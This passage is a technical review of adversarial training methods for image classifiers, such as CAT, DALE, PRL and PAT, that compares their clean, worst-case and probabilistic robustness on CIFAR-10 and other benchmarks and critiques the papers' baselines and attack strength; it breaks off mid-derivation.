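CAT has the highest robust accuracy on both networks under all three attacks. Its results varied by well under one point between runs, so luck does not explain the lead. Its lead over PGD training is even larger under the most damaging of the three attacks, at 9.1 points on the smaller network and 8.0 on the larger one. Its clean accuracy is lower than PGD training's, by 3.4 points on the smaller network and 1.7 on the larger one.

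On ImageNet, by contrast, PGD training produced a more robust network than CAT. With a ResNet50 and a limit of 4/255, PGD training reached 36.89% robust accuracy and CAT 35.91%. PGD training led by 0.4 to 1.0 points across the four attacks tested, and its clean accuracy was 63.95% against 59.23%. CAT was clearly better than Free training, which reached 31.12% robust accuracy. CAT is also a good way to save computation on ImageNet, since PGD training took about three times as long even with only two steps per weight update.

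The differences on MNIST are small. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, CAT kept 97.48% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 97.17% for PGD training. Under CW, CAT kept 94.77% and PGD training kept 93.27%.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether varied counter-examples help. Wang and colleagues picked 50 CIFAR-10 training images, generated up to 100 adversarial versions of each with their HMCAM attack, and added these to the training set. For comparison, they used the one-step attack, an iterated version of it and PGD to perturb up to 100 times as many images. They found the resulting models comparably robust against momentum PGD at a perturbation limit of 2/255, and concluded that HMCAM captures the distribution of adversarial examples from few images.

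Comparable robustness supports the conclusion only if the thousands of extra images helped the other attacks, which still needs to be checked. The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison, PGD with 100 random starts on the same 50 images. Without it, we can't tell whether HMCAM's versions were useful because of how it found them or because there were 100 of them.

### DALE and the constraint on clean loss

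Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images somewhat, and many methods control this by adding the clean loss to the objective with a fixed weight. DALE, by Robey and colleagues, instead minimizes the adversarial loss subject to a limit ρ on the average clean loss. The user chooses ρ, and the algorithm determines the weight on the clean loss.

Training lowers the sum

adversarial loss + ν × clean loss

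and adjusts the weight ν as it goes:

ν ← max( 0, ν + η × [clean loss − ρ] )

The step size η is small, 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If ρ is 0.8 and the clean loss is 1.3, each adjustment raises ν by 0.0005, which gives slightly more weight to unaltered images in training. Once the clean loss falls below 0.8, ν shrinks again. Robey and colleagues plotted this for one network. The clean loss started above ρ, and ν rose for several passes through the data until the loss came down to ρ. ν then fell, which gave the adversarial loss relatively more weight.

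The ceiling applies to the cross-entropy, so it limits both how unsure the network may be and how often it is wrong. A cross-entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.8), or 45%, on the right label. A network can meet this ceiling with 85% clean accuracy because the right label can often be the most probable of the ten with a probability well below 100%.

Robey and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the clean loss on new data exceeds ρ by no more than a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. Methods with a fixed weight lack this guarantee for the clean loss on its own. The proof assumes that the network class is rich enough to approximate averages of its members, that some network in the class has a clean loss strictly below ρ, and that training finds a suitable minimum. Nobody can verify the last assumption for a deep network.

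DALE generates perturbations with Langevin steps, normally ten per weight update. The next table compares DALE with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. TRADES uses the same KL divergence as DALE, and MART is a related method that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong.

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-step attack | 72.6 | 49.7 | 40.7 |
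| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 |

DALE with ρ = 1.1 has the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD and is more accurate than TRADES and MART on unaltered images. With ρ = 0.5, it matches the robust accuracy of PGD training, and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher. Robey and colleagues say that only the run with ρ = 0.8 reached both 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Another of their tables lists that run's clean accuracy as 83.8%, but DALE did reach both levels with ρ = 0.7, at 85.3% and 50.3%.

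The ceiling works as intended across a wide range. At ρ = 0.1 the network has 93.0% clean accuracy but only 1.5% robust accuracy. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 17.2. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.9 points and raises robust accuracy by only 3.3. The best setting depends on the network. A ResNet-50 was most robust at ρ = 0.6, with 52.0% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy, and became less robust as ρ rose further.

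On MNIST, DALE reached 94.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 94.0% for TRADES and 93.1% for PGD training. Ten steps is a weak test on this data set, since Zheng and colleagues needed 50 random starts to lower a PGD-trained network's accuracy to about 89%. DALE's half-point lead over TRADES under a single short attack is therefore little evidence that it is more robust.

### What produced the gains

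Robey and colleagues trained networks with DALE and with PGD, varying the number of attack steps and keeping ρ at 1.0 for DALE. "Robust" again means accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Steps in training | PGD: clean | PGD: robust | DALE: clean | DALE: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 43.3 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
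| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

At three steps, DALE has 8.7 points more robust accuracy than PGD training but 3.7 points less clean accuracy. The PGD baseline's small step size is a simpler explanation for the robust accuracy gap than Langevin steps finding much better perturbations. The baseline started from the unaltered image and moved each pixel by 2/255 per step. In three steps it could change a pixel by at most 6/255, so the network never trained on the full 8/255 that the test attack used. In four steps, only pixels whose gradient kept the same sign throughout could reach 8/255. At five steps, DALE's lead in robust accuracy drops to 2.8 points, and it stays close to 3 with more steps.

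The high clean accuracy of the short PGD runs supports this explanation. A network trained with one PGD step keeps 92.9% clean accuracy, close to the 94.0% of ordinary training, as one would expect from training on changes of 2/255. The network in the main table that trained on a one-step attack has only 72.6%. Robey and colleagues do not list DALE's step size, so its short runs may or may not have had the same handicap. A fairer comparison is between runs with similar clean accuracy. DALE with three steps has 84.0% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy, while PGD with five steps has 83.6% and 47.9%, so DALE leads by 2.3 points in robust accuracy.

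DALE's loss accounts for some of this remainder. The PGD baseline uses the cross-entropy both to search for perturbations and to train. DALE uses the KL divergence for both, and adds the cross-entropy on unaltered images to its training loss. TRADES uses the same losses as DALE but no Langevin noise. With ten steps it reached 49.6%, about halfway between PGD training (48.1%) and DALE (51.2%).

The two objectives are in fact the same once ν is fixed. TRADES minimises clean loss + 6 × KL divergence. Dividing DALE's objective by ν gives clean loss + (1/ν) × KL divergence, so TRADES corresponds to DALE with ν = 1/6, or about 0.17, apart from the noise. Robey and colleagues did run DALE with fixed weights, and their results at 0.1 and 0.2 bracket this value:

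| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, adaptive ν, ρ = 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| DALE, adaptive ν, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, adaptive ν, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |

With the weight held near the TRADES value, DALE's Langevin steps do not improve robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is about six points higher, but the noise is probably not the cause. Dividing the objective by six also makes weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, six times stronger relative to the loss, which can change a network considerably.

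Robey and colleagues conclude from the runs with fixed weights that DALE's robustness depends on adjusting ν during training. If so, the robustness comes from the constraint rather than the sampler. The runs only partly support their conclusion. At 86.4% clean accuracy, the fixed weight of 0.1 gives 49.5% robust accuracy and the adaptive version gives 44.3%. The adaptive version does better only at lower clean accuracy. Among the fixed weights tested, which ran from 0.1 to 1.0, robust accuracy was highest at 0.1, so a smaller weight might have closed the rest of the gap.

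Removing only the noise from DALE would show whether its gain in robustness comes from random exploration of the perturbation set. The closest experiment to this varies the noise coefficient over six values from 0.1 down to 0.000001. Robey and colleagues report that robustness drops when the coefficient is above 0.0001, but they report no benefit from 0.0001 over 0.000001, which would be practically no noise. If random exploration produced the gain, some intermediate amount of noise should work better than both extremes.

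Some randomness may still be necessary to start the search. In the version of the algorithm in Robey's thesis, each chain starts at a perturbation of zero. At that point, the KL divergence between the outputs on the original and perturbed images and its gradient are both zero, so the first step has no direction. A small random displacement fixes this. TRADES needs the same fix, so the need for randomness here doesn't favour sampling over optimisation.

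The larger doubt about CAT is whether robust overfitting weakened its baseline. Robust overfitting is a problem in adversarial training in which the network keeps improving on the perturbed training images while its robust accuracy on new images declines. The usual remedy is early stopping, or keeping the version of the network that did best on a separate validation set. Robey used early stopping for the DALE experiments. Wang and colleagues describe averages and deviations over the last evaluations of each run, which suggests they scored their networks at the end of training. Their PGD baseline ran for 105 passes through the data, including 26 after the first learning-rate cut, the phase in which robust overfitting typically sets in.

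The two groups tested closely related networks with the same number of PGD steps and the same limit, so their results are roughly comparable. PGD training gave 41.58% in the experiments of Wang and colleagues and 48.1% in those of Robey and colleagues. This 6.5-point difference is nearly as large as CAT's 7.8-point lead. Against the stronger baseline, CAT's 49.37% would be a lead of 1.3 points, with clean accuracy 2.3 points lower. CAT would also be level with TRADES, which had 49.6% robust accuracy and 80.7% clean accuracy, compared with 81.54% clean accuracy for CAT.

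This comparison across papers is not exact. Robey and colleagues used seven times the weight decay, which also limits overfitting, and the two network designs differ slightly. CAT might also have gained from early stopping and stronger weight decay. But ordinary tuning can move the baseline by 6.5 points, so a comparison with it cannot support a claim about the value of sampling. The same doubt applies to CAT's 4.9-point lead on the Wide ResNet34, for which Robey and colleagues give no corresponding figure.

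Neither set of experiments therefore shows that sampled perturbations caused a gain. To show that, an experiment would have to keep the network, loss, number of steps, weight decay and stopping rule the same and compare three versions of the inner loop: PGD from one random start, PGD from several, and a sampler with a valid acceptance test. It would also need several runs of each version. Robey and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and DALE's lead over MART is only 1.9 points.

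### Gradient masking and the strength of the test

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds, because an attack can miss counter-examples. In CAT's results on the Preact-ResNet18, PGD fooled the PGD-trained network on 58.4% of the test images, while CW fooled it on only 41.1%. Both attacks were supposed to search the same perturbation set, so CW missed counter-examples on at least 17% of the images. For the CAT-trained network, the two attacks' success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

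The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues ran a weak version of CW on this network, with too few steps or unsuitable settings. The gap appears for all four methods of adversarial training, including plain PGD training, so it is not a side effect of CAT. It disappears on the Wide ResNet34, where CW and PGD agree to within 2.5 points for every method. CW's 61.28% for the smaller CAT-trained network is almost no evidence of that network's robustness, because PGD had already shown that the true figure was at most 49.37%. The other columns could have a similar problem that goes unnoticed, since nothing in the table would have revealed it if PGD had been the badly tuned attack.

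An attack can also fail because of the network. In gradient masking, counter-examples exist, but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. For example, if a network's score for the right class beats the next-best score by 0.3, multiplying all of its final scores by 1,000 widens the gap to 300. The network still gives every image the same label, so it has exactly the same counter-examples. But the probability of the wrong class is now about exp(−300), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero too. PGD then stays where it started, and the measured robust accuracy rises.

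Training can mask gradients unintentionally. A network that trains against a weak attack can lower its loss by making the attack fail instead of by becoming robust. In the MNIST experiments of Robey and colleagues, a network trained on a one-step attack had 98.1% accuracy under that attack but 13.0% under ten steps of PGD. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting. It can happen abruptly, as in one run with a perturbation limit of 16/255, where robust accuracy collapsed in the ninth pass through the training data.

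Lin traces the collapse to training perturbations that the attack computed to mislead the network but that no longer do so. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Lin found that suppressing these perturbations prevents the collapse, and describes the network's apparent robustness as a shortcut that bypasses real robustness.

This problem is relevant to any method that, like CAT, takes only a few attack steps per weight update. The published tests rule out its simplest form, because networks trained with CAT and DALE keep about half of their accuracy under a 20-step attack. They don't rule out subtler forms, because PGD, momentum PGD and CW all follow the gradients of the attacked network and may therefore fail on the same images.

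AutoAttack is designed to catch such cases without tuning by hand. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and climbs the cross-entropy
- the same search with a loss that compares differences between the final scores, aimed at particular wrong classes
- an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the label changes
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help

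An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The second attack divides one difference in scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't affect it. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it works even where gradients are useless. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that the gradient attacks missed, the most likely cause is gradient masking.

Passing AutoAttack does not prove that a defence is robust, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and a defence may happen to resist all four of its attacks. Researchers therefore also use adaptive attacks, designed around the weaknesses of a particular defence. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum test when the sampler is used only in training, because the finished network is deterministic.

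Wang and colleagues tested CAT with PGD, momentum PGD and CW, and Robey and colleagues tested DALE with one-step and PGD attacks. Neither group's tables include AutoAttack. Another chapter of Robey's thesis compares a new attack called BETA with AutoAttack, but the strongest attack in the thesis's DALE tables is 20-step PGD. Robey warns in the thesis that heuristics in the attack undermine confidence in measured robustness when the training and testing attacks do not match.

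Choosing the settings with PGD makes the bias worse. Robey and colleagues picked DALE's settings by its accuracy under PGD on a validation set, then reported its accuracy under PGD on the test set. Among several networks with similar true robustness, this procedure favours the one that PGD happens to attack least successfully. The baselines went through the same selection, so the bias partly cancels in the comparison, but it may not cancel completely because DALE has more settings to choose, including ρ and the temperature.

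The published figures give little basis for predicting whether AutoAttack would shrink DALE's lead, remove it or leave it unchanged. The results are also from 2020 and 2021, so their robust accuracies of about 50% don't show the best that adversarial training can now achieve on CIFAR-10.

### Bayesian and distributional versions

CAT and DALE each produce one set of weights. A Bayesian method treats the weights as uncertain too, so it returns a collection of networks and averages their predictions. Sampling both the perturbations and the weights goes back at least to Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which Ye and Zhu proposed in 2018. It uses Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. The sampler alternates between drawing adversarial data for the current weights and drawing weights for the current adversarial data.

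Gibbs sampling needs a single joint distribution from which the rules for these two kinds of draw both follow. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) prove in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that no such distribution exists for this method.

A small example shows how an attacker and a trainer can produce such a contradiction. Suppose there are two perturbations, a and b, and two networks, A and B. Network A has a loss of 0 on a and 1 on b, and network B has the reverse. The attacker draws a perturbation with probability proportional to exp(loss), so against either network it is e (about 2.7) times as likely to draw the perturbation with loss 1 as the one with loss 0. Under any joint distribution with these odds, the high-loss pairs are together more probable than the low-loss pairs. The trainer draws a network with probability proportional to exp(−loss), which requires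 the opposite, so no joint distribution can satisfy both.

The networks produced by alternating between the draws may still be robust in practice. PGD training also has two opposed objectives, and it works. But the proof by Arce and colleagues implies that the networks are not a sample from a valid posterior (the distribution of the weights given the data), so the spread of their predictions does not measure uncertainty in the usual Bayesian sense.

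Later work uses Langevin sampling for both parts. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) replaces the single optimal perturbation of adversarial training with samples from high-loss regions, and trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. It also suggests randomizing the attack's step size and number of steps, because the defender doesn't know the attacker. This adds variety that a Markov chain with fixed settings lacks, and the same randomization would work with ordinary PGD.

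*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) describes two attacks based on a projected Langevin chain with Gaussian noise. The first returns the chain's final position. Apart from the effect of projection at the boundary, the chain's long-run density is proportional to exp(γ² × loss), where a larger γ means less noise. The second returns the average of all positions. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it can fail if the chain visits separate regions. For example, if the loss is high when a pixel changes by either −0.03 or +0.03, and the chain spends equal time at each, the average change is zero and the attack leaves the pixel unaltered. The averaged version therefore suits only a chain that stays near one peak, where it behaves much like an optimiser.

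Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train a single network on perturbations drawn from a learned distribution around each image, without using Markov chains. The method chooses each distribution to maximise the average loss of its draws plus a multiple of its entropy. The exponential density solves this same entropy-regularised problem, but here the solution is restricted to distributions that a computer can learn and sample quickly.

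Arce and colleagues object that random defences of this general kind often leave their assumptions unstated. In their own framework, a "channel" turns each clean input into an attacked one at random. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a PGD attack with random settings, a mixture of PGD and CW, or a separate network that learns to attack. They define a proper posterior for the weights, proportional to

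prior × product over the training data of [ average of p(right label | attacked input) over the channel ]

Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always returns one attack and the method keeps only the best weights. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect a network against kinds of attack it was not trained on.

Their formula averages probabilities, whereas the sampling methods above average losses. Suppose the channel returns two equally likely attacks on an image, and the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The average loss is 2.36, nearly all of it from the second attack. The average probability is 0.455, which corresponds to a loss of only 0.79. If training followed the gradient of this second loss with the attacks held fixed, the first attack would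 have a weight of 0.9/0.91, or 99%, and the second a weight of 1%. The network would learn mostly from the attack it already resists. That is appropriate if the attack is drawn at random, because the network then needs to be right as often as possible. Against an attacker who can choose the second attack every time, adversarial training should do nearly the opposite.

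## Training experiments scored by the share of perturbations resisted

If a network will face only random perturbations, it can be acceptable for it to fail on a few of them. Several groups have therefore trained for probabilistic robustness, the probability that the network answers correctly when the perturbation is drawn at random. PGD training does not optimize for this probability but still performs strongly on it. Which method scores highest depends on how strong the test noise is and on whether the score includes images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation.

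### Training on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws

Rice and colleagues trained MNIST networks to lower the q-norm of the loss, a measure that lies between the average loss (q = 1) and the maximum. They estimated the q-norm for some networks from 50 plain random draws per image, and for others by path sampling with 25 HMC draws of two leapfrog steps each, which takes the same number of iterations. The table gives each trained network's losses, estimated with much longer HMC runs, and its loss under 100 steps of PGD. Lower is better. The last row, from another table in the paper, shows a network trained with 50 steps of PGD.

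| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Random draws, q = 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Random draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| HMC, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| HMC, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| HMC, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
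| PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

Raising q from 100 to 1,000 improves HMC training but not training on random draws, because random draws miss the rare high losses. At q = 1,000, HMC training cuts the loss at that q from 1.268 to 0.684. At q = 10, it does worse than training on random draws on four of the five measures.

PGD training still beats every HMC network at q = 100 and above. Its loss at q = 1,000 is about a quarter of the best HMC result, although only HMC training targeted this measure. The best HMC network is clearly better only on average loss, at 0.024 against 0.039 for PGD training.

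Rice and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10, but the number of samples needed made training difficult. They describe how best to estimate the q-norm during training as an open question. Robey and colleagues retested the method in 2022, measuring the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under at least 99% of uniform random perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, HMC training scored 74.76%, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training. It also scored lower on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but higher on MNIST, with 98.23% compared with 96.66%.

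### Training on the worst few of many random draws

Robey and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Probabilistically Robust Learning (PRL), which draws uniform noise and trains on the most damaging draws. The user sets a tolerance ρ, the share of perturbations on which the network may fail. Ideally, training would lower the loss level that only a share ρ of perturbations exceeds. That level is hard to optimise, so PRL lowers an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and investors use it to measure portfolio risk.

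Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the algorithm draws 20 perturbations of an image. Eighteen have a loss of 0.2, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The mean loss is 0.38, but the CVaR is the average of the worst two, which is 2. Training on the mean would give each draw a weight of 1/20, whereas PRL gives the two worst draws a weight of 1/2 each and the other 18 a weight of zero.

The algorithm finds the worst draws without sorting them. It writes the CVaR as

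min over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × average of max(0, loss − α) ]

and keeps a threshold α for each image. If more than a share ρ of the draws reach the threshold, α rises, and if fewer do, it falls. After a few such adjustments, the algorithm updates the network's weights using only the draws above α. The search for α is a convex problem for any network, unlike the search for the worst perturbation.

CVaR can also be described using capped densities like those behind DALE. It equals the highest average loss an attacker can reach by drawing perturbations from a density at most 1/ρ times the uniform one. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker can make a perturbation at most 100 times as likely as under uniform sampling, which is far too little to concentrate on a one-in-a-billion failure.

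The theoretical case for PRL is that resisting most perturbations can require sacrificing much less accuracy, and using far fewer training examples, than resisting all of them. Robey and colleagues prove the accuracy claim for linear classifiers on two classes with normally distributed data. As the number of input values d grows, the accuracy lost by resisting all perturbations does not vanish, while the accuracy lost by resisting a fixed share below 100% shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They also construct learning problems in which worst-case robustness takes many more training examples than ordinary learning, while probabilistic robustness takes no more.

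A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of that dimension, only 1% of them shift a linear classifier's score in the harmful direction by more than 4.2% of the largest possible shift, and only one in a million shifts it by more than 8.6%. The classifier can therefore resist 99% of perturbations with less than a twentieth of the margin it would need to resist them all.

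In the group's CIFAR-10 experiments, PRL nearly matched ordinary training in clean accuracy and had the highest probabilistic score. The last column uses a tolerance of 1%.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Images within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| HMC (method of Rice and colleagues) | 85.07 | 3.24 | 74.76 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
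| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| PRL | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Robey and colleagues write that PRL beats all other methods here by more than six points, but its lead is 6.2 points over PGD training and only 5.65 over DALE. PRL has almost no worst-case robustness at this setting, with 0.71% accuracy under PGD attack. A smaller ρ restores some of it but lowers clean accuracy.

### Images that the network gets wrong from the start

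Much of PRL's lead over PGD training comes from clean accuracy. A network that mislabels the original image will usually mislabel most perturbed versions too, so PGD training loses nearly 16 points before any noise is added. Dividing each score by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of perturbations resisted on images the network labels correctly. By this estimate, PGD training scores higher, at 97.6% compared with 94.4% for PRL.

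In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks with 13 methods. They concluded that PGD and related methods improve probabilistic robustness "for free", while training for probabilistic robustness does not provide worst-case robustness. The table shows part of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel and a tolerance of 1%. Because the published score covers only correctly classified images, the last column multiplies it by clean accuracy to approximate the share of all test images within tolerance. KL-PGD uses the KL divergence to search for perturbations and the cross-entropy as its training loss.

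| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Within tolerance, correct images | Within tolerance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR (PRL) | 89.91 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 98.14 | 85.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 |

PGD training is better in the fourth column, which counts only correctly classified images, but not in the fifth, which counts all images. In the fifth, training on one random perturbation per image does best, and PGD training falls below ordinary training. The fifth column is more relevant to a user who needs the right answer as often as possible, because a stable wrong answer is no use. A researcher measuring how much stability a method adds has a reason to use the fourth.

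With stronger noise, PGD training does better on both measures. At 0.08 per pixel, noise training still has the higher average probability of a right answer over all images, about 86% compared with 82% for PGD training. At 0.1 the averages are about 78% for noise training and 81% for PGD training, and at 0.12 they are about 66% and 80%. The networks trained on noise do well near the noise level they trained on but lose accuracy quickly beyond it.

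Zhang and colleagues suspect an inconsistency in the code for PRL, which includes misclassified images in the probabilistic score. They object that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not meaningfully robust. The published figures suggest a less serious problem, because the score appears to count misclassified images as failures, which fits the definition Robey and colleagues give. If the code had rewarded stable wrong answers, PGD training should have scored close to 98%, but it scored 82.32%, just below its clean accuracy.

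Under that definition, an image can count as robust even if its unaltered version is mislabeled, as long as the network correctly labels 99% of its perturbed versions. This is because the original image is a single point with no weight in the noise distribution.

The two groups also disagree on whether selecting the worst draws improves on plain noise. For Robey and colleagues, noise training was no better than ordinary training, and PRL gained nine points. In *PRBench*, noise training gained about four points over all images, and the CVaR method lost two. The two groups' CVaR networks may be at different points on the trade-off set by ρ, since the *PRBench* network had lower clean accuracy and 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 0.71% in the original experiments. In those original experiments, noise training did not raise accuracy even under the same noise (91.15%, against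 91.31% for ordinary training), which suggests that this baseline was weak.

The CVaR-trained network's 33.45% accuracy under PGD clearly overstates its robustness, since it had 0.0% accuracy under both the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

### Training on the widest region of counter-examples

AT-PR (adversarial training for probabilistic robustness) keeps the min-max structure of PGD training but changes the inner problem. Zhao describes it as a search for the counter-example with the widest ball around it containing only counter-examples. This search favors a broad region of moderate loss over a narrow peak of very high loss.

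Finding that ball exactly is intractable, so the algorithm runs PGD ten times per image from random starts, varying the step size and number of steps. It then searches for the decision boundary near each counter-example to estimate how wide its region is. Training uses the counter-example with the widest region. The method has no target density, so it is an optimiser with restarts rather than a sampler.

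Even a wide region of harmful perturbations fills almost none of a perturbation set with thousands of dimensions, so removing one would not change the measured probability of failure. AT-PR targets the widest regions in the hope of lowering the share of harmful perturbations most. If it does improve probabilistic robustness, it must do so by changing the network elsewhere, for example by moving long stretches of the decision boundary away from the data.

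*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang et al., 2025) trains 38 networks and reports larger gains in probabilistic robustness than worst-case training gives. In *PRBench*, the gains over PGD training are small. On correctly classified images, AT-PR raises the average probability of a right answer from 99.63% to 99.68% at a noise level of 0.03 and from 94.85% to 95.46% at 0.12. Compared with PGD training, its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3 points lower. KL-PGD, which changes only the loss used in the search, has higher accuracy than AT-PR both on clean images and under AutoAttack, though its probabilistic score is 0.7 points lower at 0.12. The widest-region rule may therefore add little.

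### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang and colleagues train on Langevin chains in the newest of these methods, Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT). (Andi Zhang led this work and Yi Zhang led both AT-PR and *PRBench*. Xingyu Zhao and Siddartha Khastgir are co-authors of all three, so none of these comparisons is independent.)

For each training picture, PAT works as follows:

1. Start from a picture of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
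2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
3. Take a gradient step of size 0.3 that raises 0.42 × loss − 0.3 × squared distance from the original picture.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the chain has taken 100 steps, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Train on the result, with a weight that falls as its loss rises.

Starting from noise does little by itself to widen the search, because the distance term removes 18% of the remaining gap to the original picture at each step. After 25 steps, less than 1% of the starting noise is left. Different starts lead to different end points only if the loss gradient pushes the chains apart on the way.

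PAT's chain also adds far too little noise to sample from its stated density, the Gibbs density with constants 0.42 and 0.3. With steps of 0.3, the textbook Langevin rule would need noise of about 0.77 per pixel. Noise of 0.001 is equivalent to making both constants roughly 600,000 times larger, so PAT, like DALE, is very close to being an optimiser rather than a sampler.

If the chain settles, the pull towards the original picture balances the push of the loss, and each pixel has changed by 0.42/(2 × 0.3) = 0.7 times the gradient of the loss at that pixel, apart from a little noise. A pixel changes by 8/255 only if its gradient is about 0.045. PAT has no fixed perturbation limit, and its changes shrink as training makes the gradients smaller, while PGD still moves pixels with small gradients by its full step. This difference may explain why networks trained with PAT do worse under PGD attacks.

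The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness, estimated from 100 random perturbations per image at two noise scales. CLP (clean logit pairing) is an adversarial training method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and its perturbed version.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
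|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 44.11 | 95.37 | 78.77 |
| MART | 78.56 | 51.30 | 94.26 | 78.29 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

At the larger scale, PAT gains 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness over PGD training but loses 13.3 points of robust accuracy. At the smaller scale, it gains only 0.3 points of probabilistic robustness. On CIFAR-100 with the same type of network, PAT has a probabilistic robustness of 59.78% at scale 0.2, compared with 46.90% for PGD training, but its robust accuracy is 17.50%, compared with 22.48% for PGD training.

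PAT's lead over the strongest baseline is smaller than its lead over PGD. At scale 0.2, it beats the strongest baseline by 1.9, 0.3, 3.5 and 0.6 points across two networks and two data sets. The scores are so far above clean accuracy that they must exclude misclassified images, but PAT still ranks first in all four cases when each method's score is multiplied by its clean accuracy.

The test favours PAT, though, because the baselines were trained on changes of up to 8/255 (0.031) per pixel, and the test's noise scales are three to six times as large. PGD training with a larger limit might close the gap. The tables also include no network trained on the test noise itself, which is the most direct way to prepare for it and the approach that PAT's own theory supports.

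### The lower bound on probabilistic robustness

Zhang and colleagues derive PAT from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound involves the two factors of the Gibbs density: Gaussian noise around the original, which also defines the robustness to be measured, and a second density proportional to exp(c × loss). Pushing the two apart should leave fewer pictures that are both close to the original and misclassified. Formally,

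probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (log Z − H − KL) / γ

Z is the sum of exp(c × loss) over all possible pictures, H is the entropy of the noise, and KL is the divergence of the noise from the second density. The constant γ is c times the lowest loss of any counter-example.

The formula becomes much simpler when the divergence is written out. By definition,

KL = log Z − H − c × (mean loss under the noise)

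so the bracket equals c times the mean loss. The constant c then cancels against the one in γ, which leaves

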